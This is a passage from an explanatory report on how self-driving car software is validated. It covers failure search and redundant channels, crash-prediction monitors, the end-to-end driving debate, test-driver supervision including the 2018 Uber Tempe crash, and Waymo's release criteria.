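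Many search methods cannot give that rate because they choose new tests based on earlier results. A fuzzer that finds failures under certain conditions runs more tests under similar conditions, which raises its failure count even though the car has not changed. To correct for this, engineers would need to know how likely the fuzzer was to choose each test, how often the same conditions occur on the road, and how much of the danger the search had missed. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that methods for finding failures usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

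Researchers can measure what a search misses if they know the full range of failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) proposes comparing the failures a generator finds with the true distribution of failures, which researchers can get from a very large number of random simulations. For commercial software, engineers usually can't run enough random simulations to make that comparison.

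Even unlimited computing would not solve the problem of unknown scenarios. A simulator draws from the situations its designers or training data provided, and nobody can assign a probability to a situation that hasn't been described.

Engineers can estimate how often new types of event appear on the road. Suppose they sort 1,000 conflicts into types and find 20 types that occur only once. Using a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, they would put the probability that the next conflict will be of a new type at about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. That figure depends on how finely they divide conflicts into types, and it doesn't show whether the next new type will be a harmless delay or a fatal crash.

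## Testing the neural networks inside the driving system

Scenario searches check how driving software behaves without examining how it works. With ordinary software, engineers can also check the code against its specification, and this check covers inputs that no test has tried. They can't do this for most of what a neural network does. Instead, they inspect the training data, add a second system that should fail in different situations, and monitor the network while the car drives.

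### Why engineers can't verify a network like other software

An engineer can prove that a rule-based program keeps the right gap to the vehicle ahead at every speed, because a formula defines that gap. A neural network that detects pedestrians can't be checked this way, because engineers have no complete definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixel brightness. Mathematicians can prove narrower properties, for example that a network gives the same answer for a particular image when every pixel changes very slightly. Such a proof covers only that image and its near-copies, and it doesn't show that the answer is right.

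A network can also fail without any error in its code or training program. For example, it would learn to ignore pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars if labellers regularly left them out. The car industry has one standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262, and another, ISO 21448, for hazards in a system that is working as designed. In its safety report, NVIDIA discusses missed pedestrians under ISO 21448 and asks that such failures be rare enough, which is a statistical requirement rather than a proof of correctness.

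Retraining makes verification even harder. An engineer who edits a rule for railway crossings can list the parts of the program that use it and retest them. But retraining adjusts the network's parameters together, and each parameter can affect the response to many scenes. Extra training on railway crossings may therefore change how the car responds to cyclists, so companies have to check for regressions even in behaviour they did not intend to change.

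### Sound data and complete data

A network's behaviour depends heavily on its training data, so NVIDIA examines the data as rigorously as the network. According to the National Academies committee, this involves asking whether a sample is sound and whether the data set is complete.

A sample is sound if it is valid and the network could really receive it. A simulated lidar scan in which the laser pulses pass through a lorry is unsound, because no real sensor would produce it. Engineers can look for such errors one sample at a time by checking labels against the scene, replaying recordings, and comparing simulated data with real data.

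A data set is complete if engineers have identified every sample that could affect safety. They can't show this by inspecting the data, because they would have to compare it with a list of everything that can happen on the road. Waymo's carefully prepared scenarios, for example, did not cover 25% of the conflicts that its engineers later used to check them. Even known conditions soon have too many combinations to list. Twenty features that may or may not be present, such as rain, low sun or a crowd, can combine in more than a million ways. The network may also respond to features that nobody thought to list.

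Companies deal with this by limiting where the car drives and looking for gaps in the data. They analyse the limits of the operational design domain and study failures that earlier tests didn't catch but that appeared in test cars or the working fleet. These methods mainly address completeness, while the committee's report describes the remaining difficulty as one of soundness. A company that excludes snow from its domain needs less training data about snow, but its cars must still reliably recognise when snow starts to fall.

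### Two channels and the failures they share

Since a network will always have some way of failing, engineers can add a second channel, a separate system that does the same job. Suppose the car is in danger only if both channels miss a hazard. If each misses it with probability p and their failures are independent, both miss it with probability p². When p is one in 10,000, p² is one in 100 million.

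Real channels are seldom fully independent. They may share a camera, or they may both have learned from recordings that contained no overturned lorries. Engineers call the resulting failures common-cause failures. If b is the fraction of each channel's failures that have a shared cause, then approximately:

probability that both fail = p² + b × p

When p is 0.0001 and b is 0.05, the first term is 0.00000001 and the second is 0.000005. The two channels fail together about once in 200,000 hazards, roughly 500 times as often as independent channels would. The second channel still helps, because a single channel would fail 20 times as often as the pair.

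| Share of failures with a common cause | How often both channels fail |
|--|--|
| None | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 50 million |
| 1% | 1 in 990,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 200,000 |
| All | 1 in 10,000 |

Shared failures also limit the benefit of improving each channel. If engineers make both channels ten times as reliable but b stays at 5%, joint failures become about ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer if the channels were independent.

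Measuring b, the share of one channel's failures in which the other channel also misses the hazard, requires many failures. To show with 95% confidence that b is below 5%, engineers would need about 60 failures of one channel, with the other detecting the hazard every time. To show that it is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000. If a channel fails once in 10,000 hazards, they would have to test it on about 300 million hazards, including whatever situations cause both channels to fail together.

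### NVIDIA's arbiter

Two neural networks are a poor choice for the two channels, because engineers have no established way to analyse the failures they share. NVIDIA's safety team showed the National Academies committee a design that pairs a network with rule-based software instead. A third component, the arbiter, chooses the better decision given the risk. If the network selects continuing at 30 miles an hour and the rule-based software calls for braking because of a lidar reflection in the lane, the arbiter has to weigh a possible collision against braking unnecessarily.

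NVIDIA argues that if each channel has a failure rate of 10^(−n), the two combined can achieve 10^(−2n). This calculation squares the failure rate of a single channel, so it requires the channels to fail independently. The committee says the result holds only if the channels are diverse, independent and sufficiently free from common-cause failure.

Engineers would first have to show that the rule-based software meets the required failure rate in the same situations as the network. That may be feasible for detecting a solid object ahead, but it is much harder for predicting whether a person at the kerb will step out. They would also have to identify what the network and the rule-based software share, including sensors, computers, power supplies and requirements. If the rule-based software gets its list of objects from the network, both will miss any pedestrian the network fails to detect.

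The arbiter can fail too. If two independent channels each fail with probability p, the probability that exactly one fails is about 2p. If the arbiter then makes the wrong choice with probability q, it adds about 2pq to the failure rate. When p is 0.0001 and the arbiter is wrong in one such case in a hundred, it adds about 0.000002, which is 200 times p², the probability that both channels fail.

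A simpler arbiter could brake whenever either channel reports a hazard. It would rarely miss one, but it would brake unnecessarily about twice as often as a single channel, and the car behind might hit the braking car. The committee reported no measurements of how often both channels fail together or how often the arbiter makes a mistake, so 10^(−2n) is a target that engineers still have to justify for each system.

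NVIDIA's current products follow a similar pattern. According to NVIDIA, its DRIVE AV software has a safety-certified system for perception and planning alongside an end-to-end network that runs a model called Alpamayo. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing Alpamayo with independent safety checks. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components. Certification is useful evidence that engineers developed the conventional software carefully, but it does not show how often that software and Alpamayo would miss the same hazard.

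### Waymo's onboard validation layer

The validation layer in Waymo's cars checks each path that the driving model proposes. The Foundation Model passes information between its parts as learned numbers that people can't read, but it also produces an explicit list of objects and road features that Waymo can check a path against.

Waymo has not published the individual checks, but a physical one could work like this. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres a second, and the proposed path has it start braking 12 metres from a stopped van. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 15² / (2 × 12), or 9.4 metres per second squared. That is more than the maximum of 8.3 in Waymo's model of an attentive human driver, so the check would reject the path, and the car would need to brake sooner or steer around the van.

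Waymo's validation layer is more complicated than a set of such formulas. Waymo describes it as a separate AI-based system that uses reinforcement learning and reasoning techniques inspired by generative AI. Learning could help it handle cases that a fixed rule would get wrong, such as when a car needs to cross a solid line to pass a fallen tree. But the layer is then also a learned system that engineers can't fully verify, so NVIDIA's argument for pairing a network with rules does not automatically apply to it.

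Engineers could test the layer by giving it paths they know to be dangerous and counting how many it rejects, then giving it safe paths and counting false alarms. They should also repeat the test after deleting or moving objects in the list, because a layer that rejects every dangerous path when the list is correct might reject none when a pedestrian is missing from it. Waymo's accounts give no detection or false alarm rates for the layer.

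### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks for signs of trouble during a drive so that the car can slow down or stop before a failure. Some monitors detect inputs that differ from the training data. SelfOracle, a research system, uses a network called an autoencoder, which compresses a camera image and then tries to rebuild it. After training on ordinary driving, the autoencoder should rebuild images of dry roads accurately but make large errors on images of flooded ones. A large error suggests that the image may also be unfamiliar to the driving network.

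Unfamiliar scenes are often harmless, however. A hot-air balloon beside the motorway may trigger an alarm without posing any danger, while a car that pulls out too close is dangerous but may look like thousands of others. NVIDIA is researching models that predict how a scene will develop, so that the car can respond only to anomalies that affect safety.

### How well monitors predict collisions

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a monitor to predict crashes directly. The monitor reads the outputs of perception, prediction, planning and control in Baidu's Apollo software over the last ten frames, then estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. The researchers searched for simulated scenarios in which the monitor made mistakes, then retrained it on them.

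They tested it in the CARLA simulator on a motorway where vehicles cut in, and at a junction where the car had to cross other traffic. They compared it with SelfOracle, with time to collision, and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances. Any monitor can detect more dangers if it warns more readily, so the researchers set each one to raise false alarms in about 5% or 1% of safe frames. The table gives the share of dangerous frames, meaning those within three seconds of a crash, that each monitor detected:

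| Monitor | Motorway, 5% false alarms | Motorway, 1% | Junction, 5% | Junction, 1% |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Time to collision | 23.1% | 0% | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| RSS | 31.8% | 10.8% | 26.9% | 10.3% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 8.3% | 52.5% | 23.5% |
| EvoEye before the extra training | 47.0% | 17.6% | 76.3% | 54.3% |
| EvoEye | 53.9% | 22.0% | 77.6% | 55.8% |

EvoEye did best at both settings, and the monitor needs only about 6 milliseconds per prediction on an ordinary processor. But it is far too unreliable to control the brakes by itself. False alarms in 5% of safe frames add up to three minutes of alarms per hour of safe driving, and false alarms in 1% add up to 36 seconds. At the 1% setting, EvoEye also missed 78% of the dangerous frames on the motorway.

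A monitor can miss some frames and still warn of a crash in time. With the 1% setting and a requirement of three warnings in a row, the version before the extra training detected 33.3% of crashes on the motorway and 82.6% at the junction. The warnings came on average about two seconds before impact. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared can stop in just under two seconds from 15 metres a second, but needs nearly four from 30 metres a second. On a motorway, such a warning might therefore only reduce the speed of impact, unless the car could swerve.

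Crashes were also common in these tests, occurring in 25 of the 100 motorway runs and 92 of the 177 junction runs. Even so, only 23.5% of the motorway frames in which EvoEye gave a warning at the 5% setting were dangerous. Dangerous moments are many thousands of times rarer on real roads, so almost every warning there would be false at the same settings.

The monitor also depends on the system it checks. Cheng and colleagues measured its performance with a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed dangers and false warnings. On the motorway at the 1% setting, a version that read only perception and prediction data scored 26.1, compared with 5.1 for a version that read only planning and control data. Most of the useful information therefore came from Apollo's perception and prediction, so a vehicle that Apollo fails to detect may also be missing from the monitor's input.

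The extra training reduced the monitor's blind spots but did not remove them. Among crashes that the original version had missed, it raised detection of dangerous frames at the 1% setting from 1.7% to 13.9% on the motorway and from 6.3% to 11.5% at the junction. When the monitor was instead retrained on randomly chosen scenarios, detection across all the junction tests at the 5% setting fell from 76.3% to 74.5%, although a difference that small may be due to chance. The researchers used only one driving system and no real cars.

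Failure prediction is easier to use before release, because a false alarm in a simulator wastes computing time but endangers nobody. Naziri and Stocco's program, which turns near misses into new tests, uses failure prediction in this way and found more failures than SelfOracle did.

### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Tesla and Wayve use end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into a path or steering commands. In August 2026 Waymo argued that the decisions of a pure end-to-end system are hard to understand, and called its separate validation layer "non-negotiable" for expanding Level 4 driving safely. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates.

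Waymo trains its own Foundation Model end to end, so that a mistake in the final path can lead to corrections in perception as well. It also replaced many of its older specialised networks with a few large ones, because the collection had become too hard to maintain. The disagreement over end-to-end driving is mainly about whether the car also needs an explicit list of objects and a separate check on its decisions.

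Waymo's driverless miles are good evidence that a system with these features can work. They don't show how much the features contribute, because Waymo has not published results for the same network without its validation layer. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would also favour Waymo, because of its long head start.

Wayve argues that rules make a car less safe in unusual situations. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Claims Journal that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" when something unpredictable happens (*Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). This is a strong objection to writing a separate rule for every situation, but a weaker one to a rule against hitting solid objects, because that rule covers mattresses as well as vans if the sensors detect them. Wayve's own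 network produces a safety map of the surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths, so Wayve also sees a need for an intermediate step between raw images and steering.

Waymo combines learning with explicit checks and runs the largest driverless service in the United States, so such a combination can work. Extra components can still interfere with each other, as the arbiter calculation shows. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that combining rules with an end-to-end network can produce "the worst of both worlds" or simply add cost and complexity, but he gives no measurements to support this.

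Kendall also says that engineers now have good tools for understanding networks, and that nobody should expect to trace an intelligent machine's decision to one line of code. Research partly supports him. In Nature, Motional and MIT researchers described the Concept-Wrapper Network, a method for making black-box driving networks easier to interpret. Engineers can also learn about a network by changing its inputs. Zhu and colleagues did this and discovered that a planner was slowing down because of its acceleration reading. Such methods help engineers find and repair a fault, but they don't show how many faults remain. Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in Japan, but its technology chief told Reuters that it is still "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

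Wayve's best evidence is how quickly its system adapts to new places. The company has tested it in hundreds of cities without mapping them first, and Kendall says it was ready for journalists to try in Tokyo four months after Wayve first drove there. This is good evidence that the network can handle new places with a person supervising, but much weaker evidence that the car would be safe without supervision. The rides that Wayve (2026) launched with Uber in London in September are also supervised.

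Tesla argues that information is lost between separate modules. For example, a module that represents a deer only as a box with a position and speed may discard signs that the deer is about to run. Teslarati reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, gave a similar example of animals that may or may not intend to cross. He wrote in a post that the boundary between perception, prediction and planning is poorly defined, and that human values are easier to learn from data than to put into code. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* quotes the post, including his concession that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first.

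This is a good argument for end-to-end training, but it doesn't rule out a separate check. Waymo's model keeps the richer learned information and also produces the list of objects. Tesla has built tools to interpret and test its network, including a simulator that is itself a neural network, but it still has to show on the road that the car is safe without a driver. In September 2026 Tesla put a few driverless Cybercabs, its purpose-built taxis, into paid service in Austin. The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* reports that only employees and fans attended the launch. A few cars can't quickly drive enough miles to measure how often rare crashes happen.

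NVIDIA supplies an end-to-end model but recommends checking it, and in its safety report calls for guardrails and good estimates of a model's uncertainty. Alpamayo also outputs reasons for its decisions, which may help engineers diagnose mistakes, but they would need to test whether the stated reasons are the real ones. For example, if the stated reason for slowing is a cyclist, they could remove the cyclist from the simulated scene and see whether the car still slows.

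Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be faster to develop but told Reuters, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other." A developer could test the value of a separate check by running the same network through the same simulated conflicts with and without it. The developer could then count the crashes that the check prevents, those it causes by braking or swerving unnecessarily, and those that happen either way because the network and the check both missed the same hazard.

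## Human test drivers behind the wheel

During tests of new software in traffic, the test driver has to notice when the car is about to make a mistake and take over in time by steering or braking. If the software works well, the driver may do nothing for hours but must still be ready to act within a second or two.

*Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in April 2026, defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who monitors the road and the system and can take control immediately. Staff who help a car remotely are not test drivers under this definition.

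### Selecting, training and monitoring test drivers

In California a test driver must have held a licence for three years with almost no violations, and must not have caused a crash that hurt or killed anyone. Anyone convicted of drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years is ineligible. Each testing company designs its own driver training, which must include defensive driving and practice in recovering from hazards.

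The industry's guidance is more detailed. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) advises companies to choose people who like new technology but are "not naively confident" in it. Trainees first practise ordinary driving on a closed course, then learn what the sensors can and can't detect. In fault-injection training, instructors make the system fail on purpose so that the trainee has to take over. The consortium says companies should never do this on public roads.

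The consortium recommends two people in the car for early tests, so that one can concentrate on the road while the other watches the system and takes notes. It suggests a 15-minute break every two hours as a starting point and bans personal phones while the system is driving. It also wants companies to monitor the driver's attention, with live warnings or by reviewing recordings.

SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (J3018, 2020) covers the same topics for Levels 3 to 5. The 2020 edition incorporated the consortium's advice and changed the document from an information report to a recommended practice. It recommends that companies pair novices with experienced testers and report unexpected behaviour consistently. Engineers may adjust the software during a drive only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable. The standard does not cover remote test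 drivers, because too little was known about remote testing. In July 2026 SAE added a way for individual drivers to prove their skills, described in *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (SAE International, 2026).

Most of this advice is based on experience and common sense. The consortium acknowledges, for example, that there is no definitive research on how long a test driver's shift should be, so it refers companies to the legal limits for pilots, lorry drivers and train crews.

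### Why supervision gets harder as the system improves

A test driver in an early prototype may have to take over many times a day, which is tiring but gives the driver little chance to become complacent. Later versions require less intervention and, according to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, different skills. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium warns that drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer.

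If test drivers become less vigilant as the software improves, they can cancel out the improvement. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 in 100 of them, so the car crashes once in a million miles. Engineers then improve the software so that it makes a dangerous mistake only every 100,000 miles. If the driver now trusts the car and catches only 90 in 100, the car still crashes once in a million miles.

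Experiments have found that drivers become less attentive as they get used to automation. For *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues filmed 20 volunteers who drove unfamiliar cars for a month. Half of the cars had a Level 2 system that steered and controlled speed. By the end, the ten drivers with this system were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The group was small and made up of ordinary motorists, but test drivers also supervise automation, and they do it for far longer than a month.

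Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues put 76 people in a car that drove itself reliably around a test track for about half an hour, then failed to react to an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one of them crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle, because they expected the car to avoid it. A camera that checks only where drivers are looking would not have detected this problem.

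Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people supervise an automated system on a flight simulator while doing two other tasks by hand. People whose system stayed at one level of reliability, whether high or low, detected about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose system alternated between the two levels. When people only had to monitor the system, they caught nearly all its failures. This is a good reason to have a second person take notes instead of the test driver.

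Google came to a similar conclusion from its own staff. In 2012 it let employees from outside the project use its self-driving cars on freeways. They had good reason to behave well, because they had promised to pay attention and knew that cameras were recording them. Google later described one who turned round to look for a laptop on the back seat while the car was travelling at 65 miles an hour. One anecdote can't show how common such behaviour was. The company gave up on a product that needed a driver's supervision and decided to build cars that needed none.

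### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with one test driver, and it had been driving itself for 19 minutes. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

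| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | What it expected or did |
|--|--|--|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Expected her to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Expected her to stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Expected her to stay still, then to travel along the next lane |
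| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently |

The software therefore detected her in plenty of time but did not recognize that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's test drivers routinely encountered them and trained for them.

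Uber designed the software to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, partly because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no warning that it had begun. If a crash was still avoidable afterwards, the car would brake up to its limits. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

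The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. By a rough calculation, braking without the delay would have reduced that to about 35 within Uber's braking limits, or to about 23 if the braking force had built up as fast as the company later allowed. Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, it avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber had switched that system off during automated driving because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between conflicting commands.

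That left the driver as the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

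She knew the route well, having completed it 73 times in automated mode. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all. On her previous lap that evening, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

Uber put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017. After installing a tablet that made it easier to record events, it removed the second person so that it could run more cars. The remaining driver had to do both jobs, with nobody in the next seat to notice if they used a phone. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked those of the driver in the crash. Uber had good reason to check more often, because it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule in the year before the crash.

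The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing drivers weakly and failing to deal with complacency. It found that the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight contributed too. It concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. A company that relies on a person to do this therefore needs other protection for when that person fails.

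### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day. It resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour, with two people in the car again. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers could spend at most four hours of a shift at the wheel, with a break after two.

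Engineers removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to reduce an impact, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The software now kept a record of an object's movements when its classification changed, and took into account that people might cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This shows the engineers had fixed this failure, but it is weak evidence about other failures, since they already knew what to look for.

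Uber also created a safety department separate from the development team. The NTSB recommended that the federal regulator, NHTSA, require every company testing on public roads to submit a safety assessment that includes its plan for keeping drivers attentive. It also recommended that Arizona review such plans before issuing permits.

### What disengagement reports measure

For about a decade, California required companies to file annual reports of their disengagements during testing, and journalists often used the figures to rank the companies. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The department says it did not design the reports for comparing companies, and they leave out commercial driverless services.

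The disengagement rate depends heavily on how cautious the drivers are. Suppose two companies test identical cars that make a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over only for those mistakes. The other's drivers also take over whenever they feel uneasy, about once every 500 miles, so it reports 21 times as many disengagements per mile. The second company may well be running the safer tests. Quiet roads and narrower definitions of what to report also lower the rate. If the public treats a low rate as a sign of quality, companies have a reason to let their drivers wait longer before stepping in.

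Sources disagree about what counted as a "disengagement" under California's old rule. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium quotes the rule as covering failures of the technology and cases where safety required the driver to take over. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, says the old rule covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The consortium avoids the word "disengagement" because people also use it when a driver takes a break.

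California has now dropped the reports, on the grounds that they gave no "meaningful safety insights". The new rules require companies to report every month each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, giving the time, place and cause in plain language. This requirement phases in 120 days after the rules take effect. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists hard braking among the new measures. The version proposed in February covered deceleration above 5 metres per second squared that lasted at least half a second and slowed the car by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour.

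This should remove many harmless takeovers from the figures, but it still relies on the company's judgement. The rules define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. If a neural network misjudges a gap while every component works as designed, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. Hard braking is easier to check because it can be measured.

### Simulating a drive without the takeover

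To find out whether a takeover prevented a crash, engineers replay the recording up to that moment in a simulator, then let the software keep driving. The simulated road users have to react to the car's new path, so engineers may run several versions with different assumptions about how quickly people brake or swerve. They count the collisions and estimate how severe each would have been.

In 2020, Waymo published results from 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix with test drivers and 65,000 miles without them. The cars were involved in 18 actual collisions or minor contacts. Simulations of what would have happened if the test drivers had not taken over added another 29, more than half of the total.

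Whether the car would have crashed without the driver's takeover can depend on small details. Suppose a test driver takes over as the car approaches a cyclist at 12 metres a second. In a simulation without the takeover, the software starts braking at 6 metres per second squared when the cyclist is 14 metres away, and the car stops 2 metres short. If the real software had reacted a quarter of a second later than that, the car would have started braking 11 metres away and hit the cyclist at about 8 miles an hour. The recording can't show which is right, because everything the sensors detected after the takeover was on the course the driver chose.

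The California DMV's new rules take account of this weakness by requiring companies to report a takeover caused by a system failure even if their simulation predicts that nothing would have happened. Simulation is still useful for deciding which takeovers to investigate first, and Waymo also used simulated collisions to find gaps in its test scenarios.

### Tesla's safety monitors

When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee it called a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat. The monitor could tell the car to stop but could not reach the pedals or steer normally. The monitor would not count as a test driver in California, where Tesla ran its service with people in the driver's seat.

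A monitor who can only stop the car has fewer ways to prevent a crash than a driver at the wheel. Stopping works if the car is about to enter a junction at the wrong time, but it may not help if the car has drifted into the path of an oncoming lorry. An unnecessary stop in a fast lane is also dangerous. But the arrangement let Tesla observe how the car behaved with nobody at the wheel, while keeping someone on board to intervene and deal with passengers.

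In January 2026 Tesla started offering some rides in Austin without a monitor, though other cars in the fleet still carried one. The few Cybercabs it put into paid service there in September are also driverless, and Tesla designed them without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's driverless service is far smaller than Waymo's. Its crash figures from monitored rides reflect the combined performance of the car and the monitor, so they don't necessarily hold for cars without one.

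### What supervised miles can show about driverless driving

California treats supervised driving as a step towards removing the driver. For an ordinary car, a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a driver before it can apply to test without one, and it must also submit a safety case. This is a reasonable way to screen out cars that aren't ready. Supervised miles expose the sensors and software to real streets, and frequent serious takeovers are strong evidence against removing the driver.

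Driving 50,000 miles provides very little evidence of safety. Even if no test driver had to prevent a crash in that distance, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the car would crash, on average, no more than once in about 17,000 miles without a test driver. Human drivers have a reported crash about once in 526,000 miles.

More miles don't fully solve the problem, because the crash record reflects the test driver and the system together. The car in the earlier example made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its test driver caught 99% of them, so it crashed once in a million miles. That makes it look about twice as safe as a human driver, but without the test driver it would crash about 50 times as often as a human driver.

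Test drivers can also make the software look worse on record than it is. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode. In one, the test driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The software might have done better, or it might have hit the oncoming vehicle.

Supporters of supervised testing can reply that simulation corrects for the driver by estimating what the software would have done without the takeover. This works best when the takeover had a clear cause and a short, predictable outcome, and less well when the driver stepped in early. It also can't detect cases where the driver's presence changed the situation without a takeover, such as when a pedestrian waited after making eye contact with the driver.

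Some parts of a driverless car also get little use while a test driver is there. When a sensor fails, a supervised car can hand over to the driver, but a driverless car has to find somewhere safe to stop by itself. A company can test this on a track or tell its test drivers to intervene only when they must. If it relies on ordinary supervised driving instead, it may log millions of miles and still know very little about how the car copes when nobody is there to take over.

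## Deciding whether a software release may be deployed

Simulation, track tests and supervised driving do not rule out every risk in a new software version. Senior staff then have to use the results to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to put the version in cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company holds such a review before it releases a safety-relevant software update, moves into a new area or introduces a new vehicle.

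### Absence of unreasonable risk

All driving carries some risk, so US law and the car industry's standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for malfunctions, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. That definition doesn't give engineers a number to aim for, so a company has to turn it into acceptance criteria, such as crashing no more often than human drivers in the same city, and set a measurable target for each.

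The company sets out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo builds one. The case covers dangers from the car's design (such as a blind spot between sensors), from its driving (such as passing too close) and from running the service (such as an intruder getting into a car).

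One branch of the argument might be that the car can avoid crashes that other road users are about to cause, supported by the results of Waymo's collision avoidance tests. A reviewer can object that the tests measure the wrong thing, or that they cover too few situations, as Waymo once found its own scenarios did.

People who want a release approved tend to collect favourable evidence. To limit this, Waymo has the safety case written by safety experts who did not develop or run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

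Waymo takes its definition of a safety case from UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. According to its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, the standard provides a process for building a safety case instead of required test criteria. An independent assessor must check the case, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessor may be internal to the company and that the company need not publish the case. Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries, has published the framework of its safety case.

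### Waymo's twelve criteria

In May 2025 Waymo published the criteria that its reviewers apply to each release. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve, listed here under simplified names:

| Criterion | What reviewers assess | Main evidence |
|--|--|--|
| Predicted collisions | Crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers | Real and simulated collisions and near misses |
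| Collision avoidance | Crashes and likely injuries when someone else causes a conflict, compared with a model driver such as NIEON | Scenario tests |
| Road rules | Scores in rule tests, and how often the car breaks the most important rules | Scenario tests, road driving and simulation |
| Blocked traffic | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that need rescuing | Predicted rates and durations |
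| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Notable events from all the other criteria |
| Severe cases | Performance where serious injury is likely | Scenario coverage and the rate at which new scenarios turn up |
| System safety | Whether engineers have found and reduced the hazards | Analyses of malfunctions, design weaknesses and foreseeable misuse |
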